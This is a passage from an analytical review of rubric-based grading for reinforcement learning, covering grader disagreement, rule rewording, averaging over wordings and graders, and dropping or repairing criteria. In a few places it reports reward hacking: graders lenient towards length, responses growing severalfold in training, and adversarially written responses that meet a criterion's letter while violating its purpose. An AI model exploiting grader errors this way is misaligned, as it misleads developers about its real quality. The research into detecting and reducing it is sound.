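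Bad grading doesn't always ruin a training run. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the same science rubrics with two different graders. One was an ordinary language model with 8 billion parameters that wrote out its verdicts. The other was a simple classifier trained to reproduce GPT-4o's verdicts from the internal activations of a model with 1.7 billion parameters. In a test on fixed responses, the first grader had a macro F1 of 0.61 against GPT-4o, and the second had 0.84. This large difference had a fairly small effect on training, which raised the rubric score from 0.232 to 0.594 with the worse grader and to 0.643 with the better one. Presumably many of the worse grader's errors were hard for the model to exploit.

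Their graders also learn GPT-4o's interpretation of the rubrics. A manual check of 600 GPT-4o verdicts on a related dataset found 91 percent weighted agreement, and the disagreements were mostly about qualities such as completeness, specificity and clarity rather than facts or hard constraints. A classifier trained on GPT-4o's verdicts could learn a misreading of "clear" and apply it very consistently.

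Yazdani and colleagues tried to get more information out of the same verdicts. Their method, Rubric Response Theory, estimates how difficult each criterion is and how sharply it separates good responses from bad ones. It then estimates the level of quality that best explains each response's pattern of passes and fails, and uses that as the reward instead of a point total. Responses with the same number of passes can therefore get different rewards. One 4-billion-parameter model trained this way met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than it did with ordinary GRPO, and 2.8 to 5.6 points more of the harder medical and science criteria. With two other models, the overall difference was 0.2 points or less. Each result comes from a single training run.

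Their tests with artificial errors are more informative about shared misreadings. They flipped the same expected number of verdicts in different patterns and scored how closely the resulting GRPO updates matched those from the original verdicts, with 100 as a perfect match. A version of their method beat a simple count of passes by 5.1 points when the errors fell on 30 percent of the criteria. It did 0.8 points worse than the simple count when the errors were spread evenly over all criteria, and 1.2 points worse when the grader was lenient towards longer responses.

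A statistical method can evidently give less weight to a few unreliable criteria because their verdicts are inconsistent with the rest, but it can't detect leniency that affects all the criteria in the same way, since the verdicts stay consistent. Leniency towards long answers is a realistic example. In the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, responses grew to about four times their original length with the weak grader and almost three times with the strong one.

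### Training on reworded rubrics

None of these runs changed only the wording of a rubric. The closest comparisons also changed what the rubric asked for. Gupta and Joshi describe a comparison by Zhou and colleagues in which training on negated criteria lowered a model's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while training on incomplete rubrics did much less harm. They also cite Gunjal and colleagues, whose model scored 35.9 on HealthBench with rubrics written using a reference answer and 32.0 with rubrics written without one. Rao and Callison-Burch used feedback from a rubric to improve a model's written instructions, but left for future work whether the improvement would hold if the rubric changed.

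A direct test would train copies of one model checkpoint, each on the original criteria, on paraphrases that experts consider equivalent, or on clarified versions. Each version would need several runs, because the differences between versions may be no larger than those between runs on identical text. People who had never seen the rubrics should judge the results, since a grader used in training would favour outputs that fit its own interpretation of the criteria. If the calculation is roughly right, rewording that only reduces random disagreement will mainly make training faster, while rewording that corrects a shared misreading should change what the model learns to do.

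## Trials of rewriting rubrics and rules

Several research teams have rewritten rules or rubrics and measured how graders' verdicts changed, but none trained a chatbot on the result. The largest reductions in disagreement come from He and colleagues, who achieved them partly by changing what the rules require. The optimistic end of the calculation above uses their figures.

### Where the models disagreed

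He and colleagues applied their 56 rules to real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, each judged whether the chatbot's response complied. For 20 of the rules, the models disagreed in more than half of the conversations. They disagreed most about a rule that a response must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", on which all five gave the same verdict in only 6 percent of conversations.

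The way the researchers adapted the rules probably added to the disagreement. With Anthropic's original principles, a model chose which of two responses did more to support a value, whereas the adapted rules set a requirement for a single response. If neither of two bread recipes mentions equality, a comparison on that principle is a tie. Under the adapted rule, a grader has to decide whether a recipe breaks the rule by not mentioning equality. The same question comes up in most everyday conversations. The figure of 20 out of 56 may therefore overstate how much readers disagree about the original principles.

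### Telling graders how to interpret a rule

One remedy is to keep the rule as written and give graders instructions for interpreting it. The researchers adapted 12 strategies from *Reading Law*, a book by Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner on how courts interpret legal texts. Under the "narrow" strategy, graders apply the ordinary meaning of the rule's words without guessing at their purpose. Under the "broad" strategy, they serve the rule's purpose, even if that means departing from its words. Under "negative implication", they treat whatever the rule doesn't mention as deliberately left out.

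The researchers tried all 12 on the five rules the models disagreed on most, using 5,000 conversations. The table shows the average entropy of the five models' verdicts.

| Rule | No strategy | Best strategy | Worst strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 (negative implication) | 0.79 (narrow) |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 (surplus meaning) | 0.71 (general terms) |
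| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 (negative implication) | 0.67 (omitted case) |
| Minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 (broad) | 0.55 (negative implication) |
| Show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.42 (harmonization) | 0.57 (consistent usage) |

An entropy of 0.55 would result if one model dissented in about three quarters of conversations and all the models agreed in the rest. Even the best strategies left a lot of disagreement. No strategy was best for every rule. Negative implication, for example, was best for two rules and worst for another.

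A strategy can also create disagreement where the models had agreed. To check for this, He and colleagues took the average reduction in entropy where the models had disagreed and subtracted the average increase where they had been unanimous. For the rule about humanity's benefit, the result was positive for only one strategy, "surplus meaning", under which graders give every word some effect. Yet all 12 strategies lowered the average entropy across all conversations for that rule. The two results differ because the subtraction gives both groups of conversations equal weight, and the models had been unanimous on only 14 percent of them.

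*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) argues that AI developers generally lack robust tools for resolving ambiguity in safety specifications, and that legal methods of interpretation could help. But a court is expected to have a reason for interpreting a statute narrowly. A developer who chooses "harmonization" for the caution rule because it produces the lowest entropy has no reason except that the graders agree more. An author who knows the rule's purpose has better grounds for choosing between a narrow and a broad reading.

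### Rewriting the rule

The other remedy is to change the text. In general terms, He and colleagues look for the wording that minimises

largest disagreement on any case + λ × penalty

where the penalty can cover large edits, excessive length or poor readability, and λ sets how much it counts. In practice they averaged disagreement over a set of difficult conversations and trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write revisions that earned a high reward:

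reward = 0.8 × (1 − average entropy) + 0.2 × (1 − edit distance)

Edit distance measures how many characters differ between the old and new wording, on a scale from 0 to 1. The penalty for edit distance is fairly weak. The researchers chose training conversations with an entropy of at least 0.9 under one of the rules. A revision that removed 0.9 of entropy would gain 0.72, while one that changed every character would lose at most 0.2.

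To measure entropy here, the researchers had a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, judge each response 12 times, once under each strategy. They rewrote the five rules on which these 12 verdicts differed most, then tested the revisions on 5,000 other conversations. Seven people also compared each revision with the original, scoring it 1 if it mostly preserved the meaning, −1 if it changed the meaning significantly and 0 if they were unsure. The table shows the revisions the researchers selected.

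| Original: "Your response must…" | Revision: "Your response must…" | Entropy | Average human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 → 0.027 | 0.43 |
| respect everyone's privacy, reputation and other rights | not infringe upon them | 0.345 → 0.096 | 0.71 |
| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | not contain content that violates it | 0.317 → 0.051 | 0.67 |
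| minimize overall threats to humanity | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 → 0.033 | 1.00 |
| minimize long-term risks for humanity | prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 → 0.016 | 1.00 |

These reductions show that one model's verdicts depended much less on the strategy it followed, which is different from agreement among independent graders. For example, the rule about equality divided the five models more than any other rule, but entropy never rose above 0.03 when Qwen2.5-32B applied it under different strategies. None of the five rewritten rules was among the dozen that divided the models most. The revisions might make separate models agree more, but the researchers didn't test this.

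### Does the rule still require the same thing?

The first rule was "Your response must discourage and oppose torture, slavery, cruelty, and inhuman or degrading treatment". The revision replaces "discourage and oppose" with "not promote or condone" and leaves the rest almost unchanged, but the rule now forbids supporting torture instead of requiring the response to speak against it.

The entropy fell because the revised rule is clearer about responses that have nothing to do with torture, such as a bread recipe. On a narrow reading of the original rule, the recipe violates it by doing nothing to oppose torture. On a broad reading, the recipe complies, because nobody would want it to denounce torture. It complies with the revised rule on both readings. Few people mention torture to a chatbot, so such responses probably account for most of the improvement. But if nearly every response now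 complies, the rule also gives GRPO little to learn from.

The two versions also differ when torture does come up. Suppose a student asks which arguments a government used to justify torturing prisoners, and the chatbot summarises them neutrally. The summary passes the revised rule because it doesn't promote or condone torture, but it fails the original because it doesn't oppose torture either. The researchers acknowledge that the meaning shifted, although their discussion mistakenly swaps the two versions. They could have kept the duty by requiring a response to oppose torture if the subject comes up. That would settle the case of the recipe, and the summary would still fail.

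The reviewers were less sure about this revision than about the other four. An average of 0.43 from seven people, with a majority in favour, means either that five thought it preserved the meaning and two thought it didn't, or that the split was four to one with two unsure. He and colleagues selected the revision with the lowest entropy among those that a majority accepted. They therefore chose this revision, which produced more agreement but was less faithful, over one that told the model to "explicitly condemn and firmly oppose" the same things and had a perfect score of 1.00 from the reviewers.

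The reviewers compared the texts without applying them to conversations. This is a weak test, since the physicians in the Japanese HealthBench study approved nearly all the criteria but often disagreed when they applied them. The averages for two of the rules also imply that only five or six of the seven people answered.

The human reviewers did catch much worse revisions. The researchers also tried a method that didn't penalise edits, in which a model saw three difficult conversations and proposed ten revisions per round. The model was told to preserve the core intent and not to tailor the rule to particular cases, but it turned the rule about long-term risks into a requirement to include an original "song or rhyme" that promotes positive behaviour. The reviewers gave this revision an average score of −0.86.

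Penalising edits didn't always prevent such changes, because edit distance counts character changes regardless of meaning. One model trained with the penalty changed "minimize long-term risks" to "prioritize long-term consequences", which keeps much of the spelling but drops the word "risks". The reviewers scored this revision −0.71. The researchers say their method doesn't guarantee that a revised rule matches what its author intended.

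### Rewriting contested clauses

In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) compared graders with people before and after a rewrite, and tested whether disagreement among graders reliably shows which clauses need rewriting.

Their five graders were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They used three datasets that people had already scored: the news summaries in SummEval, physicians' verdicts from HealthBench, and chatbot replies from a dataset called USR. The procedure had four steps:

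- Claude Opus 5.5 split the SummEval and USR rubrics into separate clauses. The 34 HealthBench criteria stayed as they were.
- The graders applied every clause to a fifth of the data, and the researchers calculated how often each pair of graders disagreed.
- In each rubric, they selected the clauses with the most disagreement, up to five and never more than half.
- Opus rewrote each selected clause once, after seeing the disputed cases and the graders' reasons. Some clauses also got examples.

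Opus rewrote 23 contested clauses and, as a control, 23 other clauses under the same instructions. The researchers then had the graders score the remaining four fifths of the data under each version. They used the human scores only to evaluate the results.

They had decided in advance to count a change in alpha as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95 percent confidence interval excluded zero. The table shows alpha among the graders and how well the panel's combined verdicts agreed with people's. The measure of agreement with people differs between datasets, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

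| Dataset and measure | Original | Contested clauses rewritten | Other clauses rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, alpha | 0.577 | 0.646 | 0.572 |
| SummEval, agreement with experts (tau) | 0.501 | 0.494 | 0.516 |
| HealthBench, alpha | 0.375 | 0.362 | 0.359 |
| HealthBench, agreement with physicians (macro F1) | 0.681 | 0.659 | 0.665 |
| USR, alpha | 0.659 | 0.685 | 0.678 |
| USR, agreement with annotators (rank correlation) | 0.730 | 0.735 | 0.748 |

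On SummEval, rewriting the contested clauses raised agreement among the graders (alpha) by 0.069, while rewriting the other clauses barely changed it. Examples can't explain the difference, because the control group got them for 16 clauses and the contested group for only 12. The graders' disagreement had therefore correctly identified where clearer wording would make them agree more. But their agreement with the experts changed by −0.007 (confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021).

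No change on HealthBench or USR met the study's criteria. This is weak evidence against rewriting, particularly for HealthBench, where the five rewritten criteria covered only 15 percent of the test cases. Even if alpha had risen by 0.07 on those cases, overall alpha would have risen by only about 0.01. On USR, the graders already agreed fairly well, and alpha rose by 0.027, below the threshold.

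### Why consensus can settle on the wrong reading

The model that rewrote the clauses had information on where and why the graders disagreed, but not on which reading the human annotators had used. Suppose three graders pass answer A in the headache example because it recommends seeing a doctor, and two fail it because it leaves out the warning signs. An editor who sees only these verdicts might change "is appropriately cautious" to "recommends seeing a doctor". All five graders would then pass the answer, raising its score from three fifths to full credit. This would move the panel further from the author's view if the author had meant the warning signs, and closer if the author had meant the recommendation. Without information about what the author meant, an editor will make both kinds of change, and their effects may cancel out.

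Han and Kim offer this explanation, but their main result doesn't prove it. They compared people with the average of five graders, which already removes much of the random disagreement. By the Spearman-Brown formula, raising alpha from 0.577 to 0.646 increases the reliability of a five-grader average only from 0.87 to 0.90. If the graders had only become more consistent about the right reading, tau would have risen from 0.501 to about 0.509. This increase is well inside the confidence interval, so Han and Kim could easily have missed it.

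The control gives slightly stronger evidence. On all three datasets, agreement with people was lower after rewriting the contested clauses than after rewriting the others, by 0.022, 0.007 and 0.012. Each difference could be due to chance, but they suggest that rewriting the contested clauses may have done some harm, and they give no sign that it helped.

Opus, which edited the rubric, belongs to the same family as three of the five graders, so it may have favoured readings that Claude models share. The new wording also did not make every grader more consistent. When GPT-6 Luna rescored the same summaries, its scores differed 21 percent of the time with the rewritten rubric, down from 25 percent with the original, but for Opus the rate rose from 9 to 11 percent.

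### Edits that brought graders closer to people

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, also compared model graders with people. They kept existing human scores for school essays and chatbots' attempts to follow instructions, and changed only the text the graders saw. The graders were GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, which are now old models.

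One edit added background about the essay task and three essays that people had scored high, medium and low. The table gives Kendall's tau between the grader and people for a set of persuasive essays. The grader always judged one criterion at a time.

| Criterion | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, edited | Llama, original | Llama, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Organisation | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
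| Word choice | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Sentence fluency | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Conventions | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The edit helped GPT-4o on every criterion but made Llama significantly worse on organisation, word choice and fluency. On two other sets of essays, GPT-4o improved by less and Llama barely changed. Llama's grading was already closer to people's, so it may have had less to learn from the examples. An edit that helps one grader can make another worse. According to Dong and colleagues, Clifford and colleagues similarly think that a constitution can be evaluated only together with the model that interprets it.

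Examples also have to fit the task. The essay examples answered the same question as the essays being graded, but the instruction-following examples came from different instructions with different criteria, and adding them made no significant difference for either grader. Explanations may matter too. Two of the original essay rubrics explained the scores of their examples, and GPT-4o did worse when the researchers cut the number of examples to three, with tau falling from 0.437 to 0.387 in one case. The same cut slightly improved agreement for a third rubric, whose examples had no explanations.

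Having the grader judge each criterion separately helped more reliably. When GPT-4o answered all the yes-or-no questions about an instruction at once, it tended to answer yes to everything, and its tau with human judgments was 0.167. With a separate request for each question, tau rose to 0.464, and Llama improved by almost as much. The benefit was smaller on essays, where GPT-4o sometimes did better with all the criteria together.

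*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested edits to criteria for grading a harder kind of text, long research reports by AI agents. Experts wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 research questions, and nine annotators judged 303 reports. Adding a few short examples in brackets to a criterion, such as the name of a relevant study or policy, raised the grader's macro F1 against human judgments by 1 to 3 points when verdicts were pass-or-fail and by 3 to 4 points when partial credit was possible.

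When a language model expanded the criteria with extra qualifiers and examples, macro F1 fell by 15 to 22 points across all the comparisons. For one agent's reports, it fell from 0.760 to 0.564. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the expansions changed the criteria's meaning and emphasis. If a criterion requires a recommendation and the expanded version requires one supported by costs, risks and alternatives, a grader will fail reports that people had good reason to pass.

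The additions seem to have caused more of the problem than having a model do the writing. Han and Kim also had Opus rewrite each whole rubric once, with instructions not to add requirements, and agreement with people changed by less than 0.01 on every dataset. Opus is a much newer model, which may also have helped.

Allowing partial credit lowered agreement with people by about 20 points in *ResearchRubrics*. Some of that drop is expected because matching someone's choice among three verdicts is harder than matching a choice between two, so the drop doesn't prove that partial credit makes a criterion less clear.

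Editing a rubric can't remove all disagreement. On instruction following, GPT-4o's tau with people was 0.79 when all three human annotators gave a response the same overall score, 0.56 when two of them did, and 0.22 when all three differed. When people give three different scores, their average is a poor target that a grader can't be expected to match. Huynh and colleagues conclude that a rubric can't fix material that is itself ambiguous.

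### What the author has to supply

Graders can find many of the clauses that need work with little effort, as the comparison with the control on SummEval showed. But deciding what a clause should mean requires the author, or at least evidence of what the author wanted. Han and Kim recommend resolving contested clauses with a small set of human labels or the original instructions to annotators. If Rao judged the answers on which graders disagreed about "appropriately cautious" and gave reasons, an editor would learn more from a few of those verdicts than from any number of the graders' own explanations.

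Those verdicts would also make good examples. In the SummEval and USR trials, examples could come only from cases that all five graders had passed or all five had failed, so they mostly illustrated what the graders already agreed on. The disputed cases lie closer to the clause's boundary, but only the author can say whether they satisfy the clause.

Looking for disagreement will miss errors that graders share. Before their main experiment, Han and Kim tested the graders on invented responses. One HealthBench criterion is met only if a response does not ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both marked it as met for a response made up entirely of questions. Haiku's explanation was correct that the response should fail, but its verdict was the opposite. The procedure did not select this criterion as one of the five to rewrite. A rubric author should therefore check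 a sample of unanimous verdicts as well as the disputed ones.

After an edit, the most informative cases are those whose verdicts changed. To find them, a developer can have the same grader apply the old and new wording to the same responses, with repeat runs to allow for noise, and then show the changed cases to the author. For the rule about torture, these would include many bread recipes, which the author would probably be happy to pass. They might also include the neutral summary of a government's arguments for torture, and the author would have to decide whether that should pass too. People who compare only the two wordings can easily miss such a case.

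The right remedy also depends on why readers disagree. Dong and colleagues describe work by Chen and Zhang, who found that extra context helps when individual readers are unsure about a case, while discussion helps when readers have different perspectives. Using one remedy for every disagreement tended to reduce one problem and worsen the other. Rewriting a rule can supply missing context or a definition. If readers understand the rule but disagree about what it should require, its author has to choose between their views, or deliberately leave the word open and accept that graders will differ.

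## Trials of combining wordings, graders and examples

If a developer leaves a word such as "cautious" open to interpretation, one way to keep any single reading from deciding the reward is to write the criterion in several wordings, grade under each and average the scores. The extra wordings are like the aliases in the Bell experiments, except that they are for the grader.

### Several wordings of one criterion

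In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested each grading prompt in an established wording and four paraphrases written by Claude 3 Opus. For example, one paraphrase changed "understandable", a criterion for chatbot responses, to "clear and easy to comprehend". When a model graded the same responses under all five wordings, agreement between its grades (Fleiss' kappa) averaged 0.40, compared with 0.89 for five runs under one wording. Wording had a much larger effect here than in the Japanese HealthBench study, perhaps because some paraphrases also changed the grader's role or the answer format.

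The table shows how closely the scores correlated with human scores on three datasets.

| Dataset | Original wording | Best single wording | Average of five | Score that most wordings gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPHELD (match with a reference text) | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Topical-Chat (conversations) | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| LLM-Arena (open-ended answers) | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

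Picking the best wording with hindsight gained at most 0.02, while averaging gained 0.05 to 0.12. The researchers prefer the method in the last column, which accepts a score only if more than half of the wordings produced it. But on rating scales, about 41 percent of responses had no such score, and leaving out these hard cases raises the correlation by itself. Filling the gaps with averages did worse than plain averaging on two of the three datasets. Plain averaging is probably better for training, where every response needs a reward.

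It would also do little for pass-or-fail criteria. On yes-or-no questions, the original wording already gave the majority verdict 94.7 percent of the time.

Subasic and colleagues did not compare five wordings with five runs of the same wording, so some of the gain may come from repetition. But repeating one wording would leave some of the variation in place, since *JudgeSense* (2026) found that rewording a prompt lowered agreement more than random variation between runs did on every task. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), cheaper models at their least random setting gave essays almost identical scores every time, but each model's scores were wrong in their own direction.

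Averaging over wordings also assumes that they mean the same thing. In a study by Subasic and colleagues, people who compared pairs of prompts rated the prompts' equivalence at only 76 out of 100 on average. If one version of Rao's criterion uses "appropriately cautious" and another uses "careful not to alarm the patient", averaging their scores rewards a mixture of the two qualities that nobody chose.

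In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had models watch recordings of robots and rate their progress towards a written goal from 1 to 5. Each recording had about nine paraphrases of its goal. When the paraphrases differed only in synonyms, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the same recording a success under one and a failure under another in 59 percent of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 5 percent. Even after averaging over the paraphrases, both models' ratings were about one point away from the human ratings, while a smaller model trained on rated robot recordings was off by only 0.26 points. Gemini and Claude evidently made mistakes about the robots that had little to do with wording.

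Grading with five wordings also takes five times as many calls as grading with one. Subasic and colleagues trained a classifier to predict when one wording is enough, and estimate that it reduces the average to about two calls per response. Their estimate assumes that one wording is enough for every response. On rating scales this was true of only 44 percent of responses, and accounting for that raises the average to about three calls.

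### Several graders

The choice of model usually matters more than the prompt. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), the model accounted for 8.7 percent of the variance in scores and the prompting strategy for 1.2 percent. Another 5.6 percent came from strategies affecting some models differently from others. Averaging over models should remove more error than averaging over prompts if the models make different mistakes.

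Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, went further and learned how much each grader should count. They used ten graders, each with a rubric for one quality, such as truthfulness, clarity or creativity. One version of their method adds up ten curves:

combined score = s₁(x₁) + s₂(x₂) + … + s₁₀(x₁₀)

Here x₁ is the first grader's score, and s₁ is a curve that converts it into a contribution to the total. Fitting the curves requires responses that already have a preference score. The combination explained 57.5 percent of the variance in those scores, compared with 49.8 percent for a plain average and 35.3 percent for the best single grader, which checked only one quality. But the preferences came from a language model playing 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive, so the result shows how well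 the method predicts a model's preferences. People's preferences may be harder to predict.

The researchers then distorted the graders' scores, for example by making them stricter or pushing them towards the middle of the scale, while preserving each grader's ranking of the responses. The plain average explained up to 40 percent less variance after this, while the learned combinations stayed fairly stable. The test exaggerates the benefit of learning the combination for GRPO, which is unaffected when a grader lowers every score by the same amount. Learned combinations also depend on their training labels. When half the labels came from simulated raters who avoided extreme scores, the explained variance fell below 40 percent. The harmlessness grader also contributed very little to the fitted score, so a developer who trusted the fit might drop it.

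In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, using either one grader or the average of two, and tested it on HealthBench. The model scored 0.296 when trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the grader, 0.338 with DeepSeek-V3.1 and 0.307 with the average of the two, so averaging worked less well than using DeepSeek-V3.1 alone.

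They did better by ignoring responses on which the two ratings differed by more than 30 percent of the scale, about 5 percent of the total. Each ignored response received the average reward of the others in its group, so GRPO neither encouraged nor discouraged it. The HealthBench score rose to 0.347, but this was a small gain over DeepSeek alone and apparently came from one training run. The model also learns nothing from the ignored responses, which may be the ones where judgment matters most.

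### Agreement among models and agreement with people

Averaging graders' scores can remove only the errors they do not share. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) compared how five models and three people rated answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. On linguistic acceptability, the average correlation was 0.356 between two models' scores and 0.357 between two people's, but only 0.207 between a model's and a person's.

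The researchers treat each set of scores as a direction in space and measure the angles between them. The cosine of the angle is the correlation, so a smaller angle means closer agreement. The next table converts their angles into correlations with the average score of two people. The last column is a separate calculation based on how closely individual people agreed.

| Criterion | One model | Five models | Unlimited models, projected | One other person | Five other people, calculated |
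|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

Averaging helped on every criterion, but most of the gain came from the first few models. On task quality, which has verifiable requirements, two models were enough to outperform one person. On the other two criteria, even an unlimited number of similar models would fall just short of one person. Five people would do much better than five models on all three criteria, because averaging people moves the result towards a view that people share, while averaging models moves it towards whatever the models have in common.

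Choosing models from different companies may not solve this. In a related test on health questions, each of the three pairs of models with the most similar scores came from two different companies.

### Merging, dropping and repairing criteria

Merging rubrics by several authors can supply a criterion that one author left out, which extra wordings and graders can't do. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) uses a prompt that combines independently generated rubrics, removes duplicates and keeps at most 25 items. It marks an item as required if any of the original rubrics did. Merging Rao's and Lind's rubrics this way would preserve Lind's warning signs. A merged rubric also needs a way to resolve contradictions between its authors.

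The opposite approach is to drop criteria that graders can't apply consistently. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, have at least three models grade a set of responses and calculate for each criterion:

consistency = (1 + responses with a unanimous verdict) / (2 + all responses)

The strictest setting keeps criteria that score at least 0.80. A criterion with unanimous verdicts on nine of ten responses scores 10/12, or 0.83, and is kept, while one with eight such verdicts is removed because it scores 0.75. An earlier method required unanimity on every response, which removes many good criteria by chance. If three graders each make independent errors on 4.5 percent of verdicts, a perfectly clear criterion has only about a 25 percent chance of unanimous verdicts on all ten responses.

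The method kept 286 of 624 criteria on one set of financial research tasks and 81 of 195 on another. On legal tasks, dropping inconsistent criteria raised kappa between the models' majority verdicts and human labels from 0.604 to 0.743. Part of this increase is automatic, because the test no longer includes the criteria that were hard to grade. Consistency only weakly predicted which legal criteria the models graded as people did (correlation 0.127). The models remained more lenient than people, passing 56 to 63 percent of cases, while people passed 47 percent.

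Dropping inconsistent criteria can also make a reward worse. In the earlier example of an answer with 12 uncorrelated qualities, suppose a grader measures six perfectly, and its verdicts on the other six correlate at 0.60 with the right ones, like those of HealthBench's physicians. The total of all 12 criteria then correlates at 0.80 with true quality. Dropping the six noisy ones lowers this to 0.71. Noisy criteria are therefore worth keeping if their errors are independent, though perhaps with less weight. Dropping them makes more sense if the model can learn to exploit the errors. The Korean graders' criterion for natural phrasing would probably fail a consistency test, but without it nothing would reward natural phrasing.

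*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) uses human preferences to select criteria. It starts with 1,000 pairs of responses, each with one response that people preferred. A model lists 5 to 15 differences between the responses in each pair, and the method merges similar items until about 20 general criteria remain. Some of these, such as length, distinguish responses without showing which one people prefer, so a repair step keeps only criteria on which the preferred response usually scores higher.

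The method raised models' accuracy at predicting preferences in new pairs from 65.0 to 68.6 percent, about the same as the best competing methods. But the resulting rubrics were narrower. On one dataset, the share of criteria that applied to a typical prompt fell from 58 to 34 percent, and the number of independent qualities they measured fell from 15 to 11. Agreement among graders also fell slightly. Roy and colleagues say the method isn't meant for rules that should override preferences, such as safety limits. Preferences can contain the same faults as other labels, as Bai and colleagues found when crowdworkers favoured evasive answers.

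A second repair makes criteria harder to exploit. One model writes responses that should score well while violating a criterion's purpose, and another checks whether they do. An editor then revises the criterion, for example by naming something that the grader should not reward. These revisions reduced the success rate of the attacks from 46.4 to 36.0 percent. Agreement among graders (alpha) fell only from 0.531 to 0.519, and accuracy at predicting preferences hardly changed. However, people confirmed only 73 percent of the violations that the checking model reported, and nobody has yet trained a model on the repaired rubrics.

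### Examples and precedents

People who grade together often hold calibration sessions, in which they all grade the same few responses, compare their results with the author's verdicts and discuss the differences. Partners in conversation settle on terms in a similar way, but here the author can correct a shared misreading. Still, the three Korean graders showed that discussion doesn't guarantee agreement.

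A language model can't retain such a session for later grading, but a developer can put the decided cases in its prompt. Chen and Zhang's case-based grounding is modeled on case law, in which judges decide a new case by comparing it with earlier decisions. For the headache criterion, the precedents might include answer A and Lind's verdict that it fails because it leaves out the warning signs. The grader then has an example of an answer that isn't cautious enough, as well as the word "cautious".

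Mukherjee and colleagues' results on health questions offer some evidence for this. Three open models' scores had an average correlation of only 0.08 with human scores. This rose to 0.12 when the researchers added examples to the prompt and to 0.13 after further training on human labels. One model that had this training and also saw human-rated examples while grading reached 0.18, compared with 0.12 for GPT-5.5. Rescaling a trained model's scores to match human ratings did not produce the same gain, so the examples apparently did more than correct for strictness. But the researchers tried this combination of training and examples with only one model, and 0.18 is still very low.

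The number of examples a grader needs depends on the task. RULERS, the method by Hong and colleagues, adjusts scores to human-scored examples. Increasing the number of examples from 50 to 200 raised its agreement with people only from 0.69 to 0.71 on essays, but from 0.28 to 0.40 on one set of summaries.

### Training on the spread of verdicts

When readers legitimately disagree, a developer can use the share who pass a response as its reward. Suppose six of ten doctors pass one answer and nine pass another. A majority vote gives both answers a reward of 1, so training doesn't favour either. Using the shares gives rewards of 0.6 and 0.9, so training favours the answer that more doctors pass.

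This doesn't necessarily require ten verdicts on every response. If a share p of doctors would pass a response, a reward model that predicts r has an expected squared error of:

p × (1 − r)² + (1 − p) × r²

This is smallest when r equals p, so a reward model trained on single verdicts for many similar responses can learn the shares. Replacing those verdicts with a majority vote removes that information.

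Sprejer and colleagues provide indirect evidence. Their curves explained 69.5 percent of the variance in the average score of all 14 characters, compared with 57.5 percent of the variance in one randomly chosen character's score. But an average is easier to predict than an individual's score, and they changed the target score in both training and testing. For a fair comparison, researchers would train one model on majority votes and another on individual verdicts, then test both with new people.

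Liu and colleagues tried something similar with the uncertainty of a single grader. If a grader gives equal probability to ratings of 3 and 4, its reward is based on 3.5. They also gave uncertain graders less weight. A model trained this way with DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini as graders scored 0.330 on HealthBench, slightly below one trained with DeepSeek alone. Also ignoring responses on which the graders strongly disagreed raised the score to 0.364, the best result in the study. GPT-4o-mini also graded the test, which may have raised the score, although training with GPT-4o-mini alone produced poor results. A model can be confident about a case that divides doctors, so its uncertainty is not the same as disagreement among people.

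Basing reward on the share of graders who reach each verdict gives some credit for mistaken verdicts, as does half credit when two physicians disagree. The developer also has to decide whose verdicts count, since doctors and patients may split differently on what is appropriately cautious.

### Costs, labels and errors

The remedies target different errors, so a developer may need more than one.

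| Remedy | Extra grading | Human labels | Main error it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging over wordings | One call per wording | None | Reactions to a particular phrase |
| Averaging over graders | One call per grader | None | Mistakes peculiar to one grader |
| Learning how to combine graders | One call per grader | Many scored responses | Differences in scale and relevance |
| Ignoring disputed responses | At least two graders | None | Rewards based on a disputed rating |
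| Merging rubrics | More criteria to grade | None | Omissions by one author |
| Dropping inconsistent criteria | At least three graders at first, then fewer criteria | None | Noise from vague criteria |
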